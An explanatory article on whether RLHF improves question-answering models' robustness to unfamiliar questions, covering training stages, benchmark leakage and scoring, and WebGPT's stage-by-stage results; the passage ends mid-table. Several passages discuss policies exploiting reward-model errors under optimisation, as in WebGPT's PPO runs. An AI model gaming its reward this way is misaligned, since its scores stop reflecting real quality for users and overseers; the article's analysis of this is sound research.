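# Does RLHF make question-answering models more robust to unfamiliar questions? The evidence, training stage by training stage

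## The claim, the three training stages and the measures of robustness

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. This makes it good at continuing text, but it is still poor at answering questions. Asked for the capital of France, a pretrained model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train it further, and one method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. OpenAI brought the method to wide attention in 2022, first with InstructGPT and then with ChatGPT.

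RLHF is often said to be more robust than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simpler method of training a model to reproduce example answers, meaning that it holds up better when questions differ from those in the training data. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook, the RLHF Book, which came out in print in July 2026, that RLHF "generalizes far better across domains". The best-known source of the claim is Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, which first appeared in 2023 and tested every training stage on inputs that differed from the training data. Lambert cites it alongside a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues, whose reward came from checking answers, not from human preferences.

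"RLHF generalises better" can mean at least these things:

1. On shifted questions, an RLHF model scores higher than the SFT model it started from.
2. When questions shift, an RLHF model loses less of its performance than the SFT model does.
3. The reinforcement-learning step itself causes the benefit, and the extra preference data and the reward model do not.

A higher score on shifted questions, a smaller drop in score on them, and a smaller drop caused by reinforcement learning are three different claims that need different evidence. If a model gains ten points on every set of questions, its score on the shifted ones rises, but the drop from familiar to shifted questions stays the same. If the drop does shrink, the cause could be better data rather than reinforcement learning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain SFT can generalise as well as reinforcement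 learning when given appropriate training data, contrary to the received view that reinforcement learning generalises better.

### How the stages work

SFT starts from prompts $x$ with reference answers $y$, and minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the reinforcement-learning name for the language model as a probability distribution over answers. Its parameters are $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the reference tokens before position $t$. The sum includes only answer tokens, so the model does not learn to predict questions.

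This loss treats only the reference answer as correct. If the reference is "Paris" and the model puts half its probability on "The capital is Paris", that half counts as error. Kirk and colleagues relay a 2023 hypothesis from Goldberg that builds on this. It says that SFT trains a model to reproduce a reference answer even when the answer conflicts with what the model's parameters encode, and that RLHF does not force it to. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to be tested by experiment.

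The next stage, reward modelling, needs no reference answers. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. The reward model $r$ is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for a small head that produces a single number, and the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, ties those numbers to choices:

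$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the pairwise loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. If both answers get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

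*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on model answers. The question is who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the annotator preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that it is worth checking the latest sources. The preferred answer is correct, since Ramaphosa succeeded Zuma in 2018, but it is also longer and more cautious. The label doesn't show which of these properties led the annotator to prefer it. A reward model trained on many thousands of such pairs could therefore learn to reward any mixture of correctness, length and caution.

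The pairwise loss also depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt does not change the loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, adds a bias so that the labellers' own demonstrations have an average score of 0, but this does not set a zero point for each question. A lower average reward on unfamiliar questions is therefore not, by itself, evidence of worse answers, which is one good reason for robustness studies to report accuracy or comparisons between answers instead.

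In the last stage the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, samples answers to a set of prompts and receives for each the reward

$$R(x,y) = \text{RM}(x,y) - \beta \cdot \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{RL}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

RM is the reward model's score. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Kirk and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, and the InstructGPT team applied the penalty token by token. The penalty is meant to stop the policy from drifting, under strong optimisation, towards answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The classic algorithm for this stage is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits the size of each update and learns a value function, an estimate of expected reward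 that makes the updates less noisy.

For any single prompt, the best possible policy under this reward has a closed form, as Liu and colleagues show:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\text{RM}(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

At its optimum, then, RLHF reweights answers that the SFT model could already give. With $\beta = 0.05$, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another gains a factor of about 7 in relative probability. An answer that scores a full point higher gains a factor of nearly 500 million, so at that setting any clear difference in reward would swamp the SFT model's own probabilities. (PPO need not get anywhere near this optimum.)

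The objective is an average over training prompts, so it doesn't directly constrain answers to other kinds of prompts. Whether the improvement carries over to them is an empirical question. Lambert's intuition is that it might, because SFT nudges a model, token by token, towards one specific text, whereas RLHF grades whole answers and also gives the model examples of what to avoid. This is plausible, but someone could have made a similar argument for the opposite result.

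### Best-of-N as a diagnostic

An RLHF model differs from its SFT starting point in two respects at once. It has had the benefit of a reward model, and it has gone through optimisation against that reward model. Best-of-N sampling pulls these apart. The SFT model samples $N$ answers to a question, and the system returns the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} \text{RM}(x, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim \pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x).$$

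Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model to choose an answer without changing any parameters, so it can help separate the reward model's contribution from that of reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers per input for this purpose, and *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) likewise chose best-of-N because it separates the reward model's quality from the workings of PPO. If best-of-16 gains as much over SFT on shifted questions as RLHF does, a reward model is enough to get the gain without reinforcement learning. If RLHF gains a good deal more, reinforcement learning is probably contributing something.

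The "probably" is needed because best-of-N can only choose among answers that the SFT model produces. If the SFT model answers a question correctly in 5% of samples, sixteen independent samples have a 56% chance of including at least one correct answer. In the other 44% of cases, even a perfect reward model has no correct answer to select. Best-of-16 also requires generating and scoring sixteen answers per question, so in practical use it is not directly comparable to a model that generates one.

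*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model, one that ranks all answers correctly, is always optimal for best-of-N. It contrasts this with policy-gradient training, where accuracy alone does not determine how effective the reward model is. A difference between best-of-N and RLHF may therefore reflect how well the particular reward model suits each procedure.

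Best-of-N also does not separate the effect of the reward model from that of the preference data. To do that, an experimenter has to give the same preference data to a method that has no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and Mitchell, 2023) introduces this method, which trains the policy on preference pairs with a simple classification loss and needs no sampling during fine-tuning. Rejection fine-tuning is a different control. It samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and runs ordinary SFT on them, so the model learns from its own correct answers without a reinforcement-learning update.

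### Rewards for preferred answers and rewards for correct ones

RLHF now means reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe for an open model, defines it this way. Training on a correctness reward may use the same optimiser and KL penalty, but the score comes from checking the answer against a known correct one, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Much of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same question and so does not need PPO's value function.

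According to Liu and colleagues, the hard part of RLHF is estimating what people want from noisy and inconsistent choices. A correctness reward gives a fairly clean signal, but the signal can be rare, because a model that never answers a question correctly gets nothing to learn from. The reward is also narrow, since a curt correct answer and a well-explained one both receive 1.

Developers keep the two apart for practical reasons. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe that runs several reinforcement-learning stages in sequence, removed mathematics and competitive-programming prompts from its RLHF stage because a reward model may judge answers to them less reliably than a rule-based or execution-based checker does. In early experiments, optimising for the reward model's score on mathematics prompts had lowered accuracy by 2% on AIME25, a competition-mathematics benchmark.

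Some studies are hard to classify. Liu and colleagues describe work by Chen and others as AI feedback because GPT-4o, a language model, judged whether medical answers were correct and gave a binary reward. For a question about factual robustness, it is more useful to sort studies by what the reward measures, which in this case is correctness. Such results can show how reinforcement learning affects question answering, but they are weak evidence about human feedback.

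### Unfamiliar relative to what?

Researchers call test questions in-distribution when they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from another. A held-out set contains unseen questions from the fine-tuning source, while a shifted set contains questions from a different source or of a different kind. These terms are always relative to the fine-tuning data. If a developer fine-tunes a model on pub-quiz trivia and tests it on medical exams, the exams are OOD, even though pretraining may have included medical textbooks and perhaps the exam questions too.

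So a good score on a shifted set may have little to do with any fine-tuning method. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that the apparent generality of deployed models could come from the training methods, from model size or purely from very large and diverse data. Lambert thinks base models determine most of a final model's potential. Comparing SFT and RLHF versions of the same pretrained model helps by holding pretraining constant, but it does not make the questions new to either version.

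Each stage also has its own data. For InstructGPT, Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. An RLHF model trained this way has received training signal from far more prompts than the SFT model it started from. If an experimenter defines "shifted" questions by the SFT data alone, some of them may resemble prompts from the later stages, and the RLHF model could appear more robust only because it was trained on similar prompts.

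### Same scores, opposite conclusions

The numbers below are invented. They give the percentage of questions that two models answer correctly.

| Model | Held-out set | Shifted set | Generalisation gap | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40 | 20 | 20 points | 50% |
| RLHF | 60 | 35 | 25 points | 58% |

The absolute OOD score is the score on the shifted set, where RLHF scores higher than SFT, 35 to 20. The generalisation gap is the in-distribution score minus the OOD score. A smaller gap is better, and SFT has the smaller gap. The share retained is the OOD score divided by the in-distribution score, and RLHF retains a larger share. Depending on the measure, a paper could conclude from the same data that RLHF is more robust or more brittle, without making an arithmetical mistake.

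The ratio favours RLHF when it is calculated from correct answers, but SFT when it is calculated from errors. The SFT model's errors rise from 60 to 80, an increase of a third, while the RLHF model's rise from 40 to 65, an increase of more than 60%. On a log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for percentages because it spreads out values near 0% and 100%, the two drops are almost identical (0.98 for SFT, 1.02 for RLHF). The gap also doesn't measure how accurate a model is, so a model that answers only 5% of questions correctly on both sets has a gap of zero despite being useless.

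The absolute OOD score is what matters to a user with unfamiliar questions. But a higher score doesn't show that a model is more robust, because a model that is better on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike will also score higher.

Many studies can't count right answers, so they report win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to another. When the other answer is a fixed reference, the win rate also depends on how good that reference is. If the shifted set has better reference answers, every model's win rate drops, even if the models answer just as well as before.

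A head-to-head win rate between the RLHF model and the SFT model avoids this, and Kirk and colleagues count a model as generalising better if that rate rises under the shift. If the judge cares only about correctness and splits ties evenly, the RLHF model's win rate is 50% plus half of its lead in accuracy. For the invented models, that is 60% on the held-out set and 57.5% on the shifted one, so the win rate ranks the two models the same way as the gap, which it always does under those assumptions. Real judges also respond to length, tone and thoroughness, which preference training tends to reward, so an RLHF model can gain in win rate on shifted questions with no gain in accuracy.

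Sample size also matters. Suppose each set has 500 questions, and treat the four scores as independent. RLHF's 15-point lead on the shifted set then has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The 5-point difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 4, because it combines the noise of all four scores. An experiment large enough to show that RLHF scores higher on unfamiliar questions can easily be too small to show whether its score drops more or less than SFT's between the familiar and unfamiliar sets.

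## Which question sets test generalisation, and what kind of shift each one contains

Moving a model to a new question set can change the wording of the questions, the fame of their subjects or the length of the answers, depending on how people built the set.

Natural Questions and TriviaQA are the usual pair for testing a change of source and style, where the phrasing and topics differ but the task stays the same. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", with answers that crowdworkers marked in Wikipedia articles. TriviaQA comes from quiz websites, where the writers knew the answers and packed clues into the questions, as in "Which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930?"

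PopQA varies how well known the subject of each question is. It uses fixed templates to turn facts from the database Wikidata into questions such as "What is George Rankin's occupation?" Each subject has a popularity figure based on Wikipedia page views, so researchers can compare famous and obscure subjects without changing the wording. One weakness is that models can guess the answers to some templates. A model that answers "politician" to an occupation question will sometimes be right without knowing who the person was.

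SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain questions that their creators expected models to get wrong. OpenAI's SimpleQA (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024) mostly covers obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) covers topics on which many people hold false beliefs. A typical question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the popular but wrong answer is arthritis. A model that imitates human text well may therefore do worse, and the largest models that Lin and colleagues tested were generally the least truthful.

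ELI5 changes the form of the answer. Its questions come from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", such as how jellyfish function without brains, and a good answer takes a paragraph or more. QuALITY changes how easily a person can check the answer. Its multiple-choice questions are about stories and articles of around 5,000 tokens. An invented example would be why a character lied to her brother in the opening scene. The hard subset consists of questions that most annotators got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the passage. This matters for RLHF because raters who are too hurried to find the right answer can't reliably prefer it.

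| Question set | Size | Answer format | Usual scoring | Shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open version) | 79,168 training and 3,610 test questions | A few words | Exact match or a judge model | Source and style (search queries) |
| TriviaQA | 78,785 training and 11,313 test questions | A few words, many accepted aliases | Exact match or a judge model | Source and style (quiz questions) |
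| PopQA | 14,267 questions | A few words | Accepted answer appears in the response | Rarer entities |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 questions | A few words | Judge model: correct, incorrect or not attempted | Facts that GPT models got wrong |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions | A sentence, or a choice of options | Human or model judge, or accuracy on the options | Popular misconceptions |
| ELI5 | About 270,000 questions | One or more paragraphs | Word overlap with a reference, or human preference | Long explanations |
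| QuALITY | 6,737 questions | A choice of four options | Accuracy | Passages too long to check quickly |

### How held-out questions leak

Researchers usually make a held-out set by splitting a collection of questions at random. Collections of real questions contain many that ask for the same thing, so near-copies end up in both the training and test sets. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) measures how often this happens. In the paper, a test question has answer overlap if some training question has the same answer, and question overlap if some training question is a paraphrase of it with the same answer.

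A program can find answer overlap by comparing strings. Answer overlap was 63.6% in Natural Questions and 71.7% in TriviaQA. To find question overlap, three annotators compared each of 1,000 test questions per set with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. They found a paraphrase for 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions and 33.6% in TriviaQA. Most of the paraphrases were trivial; of 100 overlapping pairs that Lewis and colleagues examined by hand, 81 differed by only a word or two.

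These repeats have a large effect on scores. T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that had to answer from memory, got 36.6% of Natural Questions right overall. It scored 77.2% on questions with a paraphrase in the training data, 22.2% on questions where only the answer had appeared, and 9.4% where neither had appeared. The repeated questions were about a third of the test set but accounted for roughly 70% of T5-11B's correct answers. A smaller model, BART, scored 0.8% on questions with new answers. A program that looked up the most similar training question and copied its answer scored 26.7% overall, slightly above BART's 26.5%.

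The loss of memorised answers explains only part of the fall from 77.2% to 9.4%. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to appear in the training data, so the questions without overlap also have rarer answers.

Leaks also distort the generalisation gap. T5-11B's published score on Natural Questions is 36.6%, but it would be about 17% without the repeated questions. The model would also score about 17% on a shifted set that had no repeats and was otherwise equally difficult. A researcher who compared that score with the published one would report a gap of about 20 points, caused by the repeats and not by unfamiliar kinds of question. If SFT memorises training answers more thoroughly than reinforcement learning does, the leak will enlarge SFT's gap more and make reinforcement learning look more robust than it is.

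### Removing repeated facts

Fact-level deduplication removes test questions that ask for a fact in the training data, even if the wording differs. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used it in experiments that trained models with a correctness reward. The paper treats each question as a query for a triple of subject, relation and answer. "In what year did the RMS Titanic sink?" and "When did the Titanic go down?" both ask for (Titanic, year of sinking, 1912), so if one is in the training data, the other must be removed from the test set.

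For each test question, their procedure first uses an embedding model, which maps similar questions to nearby vectors, to find up to ten training questions with a similarity above 0.8. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then checks whether any of them asks for the same fact. This removed 8.6% of the Natural Questions test set, 4.5% of TriviaQA's, 3.6% of PopQA's and only 6 of SimpleQA's 2,198 questions.

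The 8.6% that Yang and colleagues removed is lower than the 32.5% that Lewis and colleagues found, probably because Yang and colleagues trained on only 10,000 questions, about an eighth of the full training set. An overlapping test question has 2.8 duplicates in the full set on average, so the chance that a sample of that size includes at least one is about 30%. That would reduce the 32.5% overlap to roughly 10%, close to the 8.6% removed.

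This kind of deduplication deliberately leaves answer overlap in place. For example, a training question asking who created Hermione Granger and a test question asking who wrote the Harry Potter series both stay, because their subjects differ. Yang and colleagues regard this as generalisation, not contamination. That's defensible, but a model that has only learned to output "J.K. Rowling" more often has an advantage on the test question, and the gap between T5-11B's 22.2% and 9.4% suggests that such advantages could be large. A stricter study would also report accuracy on questions whose answers never appear in training.

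### Questions selected because models fail them

Frontier models now answer so many questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions correctly that the sets no longer distinguish between them. Wei and colleagues made SimpleQA for this reason, and *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by language models, describes it as a replacement for both. Human trainers wrote the SimpleQA questions, and ChatGPT flagged rule violations and tidied the grammar, though *HalluLens* wrongly calls the questions LLM-generated. A trainer could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A second trainer then had to reach the same answer independently.

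This kind of selection favours later models, because the filter model fails some questions by chance, and a different model, or even the same model after a little more training, will get some of those right. TruthfulQA is particularly affected. Lin and colleagues kept 437 of its questions after dropping those that GPT-3 reliably answered correctly, and wrote the other 380 without that test. InstructGPT started from GPT-3, so it should gain a little on the filtered questions regardless of what its extra training did. SimpleQA probably has the opposite bias for chat models, since the GPT-4 models used to filter it had already been through RLHF.

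Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong reference answers, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the reference is wrong. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions and estimated that about 3% were faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google revised the set in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They checked 1,218 of the questions against their sources and removed 145 (12%) for ambiguity or conflicting evidence. A higher rate of faults is to be expected, because they had already been favouring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong.

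The original SimpleQA was also repetitive. It contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of its answers were dates. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates, allowed only one question per source page, balanced the topics and corrected labels. They also dropped 809 questions because the source websites restricted AI developers' use of their content. These steps left 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions.

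The revised set is cleaner, but the selection problem remains. Three models scored significantly lower on it than on the original: GPT-4o, which had served as a filter, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which succeeded another filter model. Selection bias would produce this pattern, although the drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as the third filter model, was not significant.

In January 2025, TruthfulQA's creators released a new multiple-choice version with two options per question, because patterns in the original options could reveal the right answer even to someone who had not read the question. Models scored about the same on both versions, so earlier multiple-choice results are probably sound.

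A question set can also be too hard to be useful. The seven- and eight-billion-parameter models that Yang and colleagues trained started at about 4% to 5% accuracy on SimpleQA. When almost every answer is wrong both before and after training, the set can't show much about which training method makes models more robust.

### Shifts that are too mild, or only difficult

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that earlier robustness researchers chose shifted test sets because they were popular, and that many of these sets barely differed from the training data. A model that they trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive, negative or neutral scored 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on film reviews from IMDb, so testing it only on IMDb would have made it look robust. But it scored 47.4% on DynaSent, which contains sentences written to fool such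 models.

Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, BOSS, covers five language tasks, each with one large training set and three shifted sets. To choose the shifted sets, they took at most one from each source of text, excluded most sets whose texts were semantically close to the training data, and preferred those where a trained model's score fell most. For question answering, they trained a T5 model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and measured F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference. The model scored 93 on SQuAD and 89 on SQuAD Shifts, which has the same kind of question about passages from Wikipedia, newspapers, Reddit and Amazon. They rejected SQuAD Shifts as too easy and kept NewsQA (where the model scored 64), AdversarialQA (51) and SearchQA (37).

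Yuan and colleagues left Natural Questions out of BOSS because its passages resembled SQuAD's, not because it was easy. The T5 model scored 65 on it, almost the same as on NewsQA. That model was given a passage with each question, but closed-book question answering has no passages. BOSS therefore gives no reason to think that moving between TriviaQA and Natural Questions is a mild shift in the closed-book setting.

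A large drop in score doesn't prove that the shift is large. AdversarialQA uses the same Wikipedia passages as SQuAD, with questions that people wrote to defeat models, and would probably be harder than SQuAD even for a model trained on it. BOSS chooses sets by the size of the drop, so it mixes unfamiliarity with difficulty. The harder sets also showed little difference between training methods. Yuan and colleagues tested five techniques meant to improve robustness and found none that consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning. The best, FreeLB, scored about one point higher than fine-tuning on NewsQA and two points higher on SearchQA, but a fraction of a point lower on AdversarialQA.

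BOSS is more useful for what it suggests about how scores on familiar and shifted questions are related. Yuan and colleagues varied the model size, the amount of training data and the length of training, and plotted one score against the other. In question answering, the shifted score rose slowly until the familiar score reached a turning point, then rose quickly. Past that point, a model can gain a lot on shifted questions by getting slightly better at familiar ones. If RLHF raises both scores, the RLHF model should therefore be compared with an SFT model that has the same familiar score, which might take more data or a larger network. Only the amount by which the RLHF model's shifted score exceeds the SFT model's would count as extra robustness.

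### Exposure during pretraining

All of these sets except SimpleQA were public by 2023, and some had been online for years, so later models' pretraining data may include the questions and answers. Yuan and colleagues raise this caveat about their own results on large models but did not measure the overlap. In their view, researchers can be sure of a shift only if the test data appeared after the model's pretraining ended.

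A model can't recall a fact that postdates its training, so a closed-book test needs old facts even if its questions are new. The closed-book portion of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses questions that reflect the interests of many users and remain hard for models. Wikipedia must support every answer, so a model has probably seen the fact. Such a set tests whether a model can recall a familiar fact in response to an unfamiliar question, but only until the questions end up in training data.

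Exposure to leaked test questions may not help SFT and RLHF equally, even when both start from the same pretrained model. A stage that mainly makes stored answers easier to retrieve would benefit more than one that does not.

### Scores that depend on how a model answers

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to an accepted answer, apart from capitals, punctuation, articles and spacing. If the accepted answer is "Paris", then "The capital is Paris" is marked wrong, so a model can score higher just by learning to give shorter answers. TriviaQA accepts 13.7 answers per question on average and Natural Questions only 1.2, so a model trained on the first and tested on the second also faces stricter marking, as well as different questions.

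A judge model that compares meanings solves much of this, but not all. Yang and colleagues checked theirs against human annotators on 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that the humans rejected. It did reject 11 correct answers from before training and 5 from after, perhaps because the trained models answered more plainly. The humans therefore counted 56 correct answers before and 64 after, while the judge counted 45 and 59, a gain of 14 points where the humans saw 8. Yang and colleagues take the improved agreement as evidence that the models had not learned to exploit the judge. That seems right, but it also means that some of the measured gain may come from clearer wording. (With 100 answers per stage, the size of this effect is very uncertain.)

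Hedged and wordy answers also cause grading problems on SimpleQA. When Haas and colleagues had the original judge grade the same responses ten times, its grades were inconsistent for responses that added extra information, gave an approximate number or did not commit to an answer. Their revised instructions include an acceptable range for each numerical answer and have the judge ignore additional detail. A response that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as not attempted.

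SimpleQA's main score also depends on how willing a model is to guess. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly, $c$, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If the model attempts a share $a$ of the questions, this simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{1+a}.$$

A guess raises this score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model that scores 30% can therefore raise its score by giving answers with just over a 15% chance of being right, though most people would not want answers that unreliable. Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead, but someone then has to decide how large it should be.

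TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so it also scores whether answers are informative. Without the informativeness score, a higher truthfulness score may only mean that the model has become more evasive.

ELI5 is the hardest of these sets to score, since two good explanations may share few words. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), Krishna, Roy and Iyyer found that the standard word-overlap measure was uninformative and easy to game. Human preference is the obvious alternative, but it introduces the same bias towards length and tone that affects win rates. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer also found that at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set.

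## WebGPT and GopherCite: answering with sources, compared stage by stage

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were the first large question-answering models trained on human preferences whose papers compare the training stages. Both search the web and attach evidence to their answers, partly to help the raters. A rater may be unable to tell which of two explanations of why the sky is blue is correct, but can check whether a quoted passage supports an answer's claims.

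### How WebGPT was trained

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives a written summary with the question, the part of the page in view and its past actions. It outputs a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The summary is its only memory of earlier steps. When browsing ends, the model receives the question and the passages it has quoted, and writes an answer with references. To prevent copying, the team blocked Reddit, Quora and any page that shared a ten-word sequence with the question or its reference answer.

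GPT-3 could not use these commands without training, so SFT had to come first. Contractors answered about 6,200 questions in a graphical version of the browser, spending around 15 minutes on each, and the model learned to reproduce their actions, which the paper calls behaviour cloning. ELI5, the Reddit dataset, supplied 92% of the questions.

Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of model answers, 98% of them to ELI5 questions. They checked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, but they didn't have to do any research. They gave several ratings, but only the final one, for overall usefulness, was used in training. The instructions listed unsupported claims first among the things to consider, so the reward was closer to correctness than if contractors had only been asked which answer they liked better, but it was still based on preference. Pairs of contractors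 agreed 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them chose a tie.

The team trained the reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons and used it in two ways. For best-of-N, the SFT model browsed and answered 4, 16 or 64 times, and the team kept the answer the reward model scored highest. For reinforcement learning, the team used PPO to train the SFT model on the reward model's score at the end of each session, with the usual KL penalty. The PPO questions were 90% ELI5 and 10% TriviaQA, and none of them had appeared in the SFT or reward-model data.

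### Best-of-64 gained more than PPO

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter best-of-64 system to the SFT model of the same size in 68% of comparisons, and the PPO model to the SFT model in 58%. On the reward model's log-odds scale, these are gains of 0.75 and 0.32 points, so the gain from PPO was a bit over 40% of the gain from best-of-64.

Nakano and colleagues compared PPO with SFT at 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They concluded that reinforcement learning slightly improved preference, but only without best-of-N. Combining the two gave little benefit over best-of-N alone, and they left reinforcement learning out of their final systems.

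Even the 58% depends on how well the team tuned the SFT model. Nakano and colleagues adjusted the number of passes over the demonstrations and the sampling temperature, and found that this alone closed much of the gap they first saw between SFT and PPO. With a less carefully tuned baseline, they would have reported a larger benefit from reinforcement learning.

Collecting the comparisons also took labour that could have gone into more demonstrations. At 10 minutes each, 16,000 comparisons take about 2,700 hours, enough for roughly 10,700 more demonstrations. In WebGPT's scaling experiments, doubling the demonstrations raised the policy's reward-model score by about 0.13 points. If that trend continued, the extra demonstrations would add about 0.19 points, which corresponds to a 55% preference over the original SFT model. This rough extrapolation suggests that PPO's 58% was not much better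 than what SFT would have achieved if the same hours had gone into demonstrations, though best-of-64 was clearly better.

Why did PPO do worse than best-of-N with the same reward model? Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons:

- Best-of-64 makes 64 attempts, so it uses far more computation per question.
- The web is unpredictable. With many sessions, the system can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which ones were useful.
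- The reward model learned mostly from answers by SFT and best-of-N systems, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit its errors.
- PPO needs careful tuning of its settings, and best-of-N does not.

They also note that PPO makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-N with less to choose from.

The KL figures fit the idea that PPO was exploiting errors. By the end of training, the 175B PPO model had moved about 12 nats of KL divergence from the SFT model per session. Best-of-64 can move at most $\ln 64 - 63/64 \approx 3.2$ nats. By this measure, PPO changed the model's behaviour nearly four times as much but produced less than half the gain. Some of that movement could have been harmless changes of wording, so the figures aren't proof. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* later studied the problem with a fixed reward model in place of human raters, and found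 that true quality follows a different curve under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N.

### WebGPT on familiar and unfamiliar questions

On ELI5 questions, raters preferred the best-of-64 system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since they would not expect a model that only imitates people to beat them. They concede that an imitating model might still beat the demonstrators by making fewer random mistakes than any one of them.

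Raters also preferred the system's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, the team removed the citations, hired new contractors and gave them minimal instructions. The figure is less informative than it looks, because many ELI5 questions get only a few low-effort replies, and people on that forum want original, simple explanations rather than something already on the web.

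ELI5 was the main training source, so both results are for held-out questions of a familiar kind. WebGPT was tested on shifted questions using TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. The best-of-64 system's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures at every model size and with both prompts tried. In its announcement, OpenAI called out-of-distribution robustness "a challenge" and said the best model was about as accurate as the demonstrators on questions from the training distribution but behind people on TruthfulQA.

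In one failure, WebGPT was asked whether you will succeed at something if you dream of doing it and make a wish, and it answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes quotes unreliable pages like the one used here because of the shift from ELI5 to TruthfulQA. They may well be right, though TruthfulQA is difficult as well as unfamiliar.

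The improvement over GPT-3 is also hard to attribute to human preferences, because GPT-3 had no search engine and no fine-tuning on demonstrations. Nakano and colleagues credit reliable sources, which came partly from Bing's filtering and partly from their instructions to contractors. The scoring also differed, because people scored WebGPT's answers, which the team had cut to 50 tokens, while GPT-3's were scored with an automated metric.

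The TriviaQA results give some idea of what browsing can do without a reward model, because the team tested only the 175B SFT model on TriviaQA. They fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-3 on 256 questions to turn WebGPT's long answers into short ones. As a control, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the same questions without WebGPT's output.

| TriviaQA questions | GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with WebGPT's SFT answers |
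|---|---|---|
| All | 58.7% | 69.5% |
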